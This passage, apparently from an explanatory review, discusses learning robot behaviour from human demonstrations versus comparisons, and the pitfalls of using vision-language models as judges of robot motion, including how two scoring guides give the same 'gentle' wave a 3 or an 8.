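People can also show a robot what to do instead of judging recordings. They then don't have to interpret "gentle" on a form, but their demonstrations differ in style. If Anna steers left round a pedestrian and Ben steers right, a robot that imitates their average will drive straight at the pedestrian.

Robledo and colleagues give the robot a style number with each demonstration, so that it can learn several styles without averaging them. But the demonstrations still determine the ends of the scale, so a user can't ask for a gentler wipe than the gentlest demonstrator gave. The people who choose the demonstrators now choose the standard, rather than the raters.

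What people demonstrate may also differ from what they want a robot to do. Someone who drives close to the car in front may want an automated car to keep its distance. And people can still disagree about the result. In the study by Kenan and colleagues, the arm had learned from human demonstrations, but people disagreed about how human its writing looked.

Robledo and colleagues explain that demonstrations convey detailed preferences but often take effort and expertise, while comparisons are easier to give but can take many rounds. To test the two methods fairly, researchers could have the same people spend equal time on each, train one robot from their demonstrations and another from their comparisons, and ask them which robot they prefer without telling them how each was trained. Trainers can also combine the methods, using a few demonstrations to get close to the desired behaviour and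 comparisons to make smaller adjustments.

### Can a model be the judge?

A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, can judge thousands of clips cheaply and with little random variation. Cao and colleagues used two such models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score how well a robot's movement matched its instruction. Each model judged every video with two scoring guides, using each guide once with 8 frames and once with 16. Both models ran at a setting that minimises randomness, and the final score is the average of the eight results.

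The same behaviour can get very different scores under the two guides. Suppose the instruction is "wave gently" and the robot waves wildly. One guide splits the instruction into "wave", which the robot did, and "gently", which it didn't. Because the robot failed half of the parts, it can score at most 3 out of 10. The other guide gives up to two points each for the action, body part, direction, timing and style, with full marks for any that the instruction doesn't mention. The robot therefore loses only the two style points and scores 8.

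A model could give this wave a 3 under one guide and an 8 under the other every time, and that consistency would not show which score was right. The scores differ because the guides give style different weights, as human raters do when a criterion is underspecified. Averaging the scores gives 5.5, but nobody has argued that this gives style the right weight either.

The guides leave other points open too. The second guide lists "quickly" as an example of timing and "slowly" as an example of style, so a judge could mark down a wrong speed under timing, style or both. A judge following the first guide must count anything it can't verify from the video as a failure, so a robot that touches someone gently could lose points because the frames don't show the force.

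Cao and colleagues don't report comparing these scores with people's. Agreement between different models can't replace that comparison, because the models may have learned similar standards from similar data. In *PersonaDrive*, models from two other families agreed closely with the original labels (kappa 0.978 and 0.804), which makes it less likely that the labels reflect the quirks of one family. But this agreement doesn't show whether a passenger would feel comfortable in the car.

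Model judges are most useful for narrow questions with answers that someone can check, such as whether the arm stopped before it reached the man's chest. For a question like "Was it gentle?", a trainer should compare the model with individual raters as well as with their average. If the model agrees with Anna 95% of the time and with Ben 60% of the time, its scores mostly reflect Anna's standard, and so will the behaviour of a robot trained on them.
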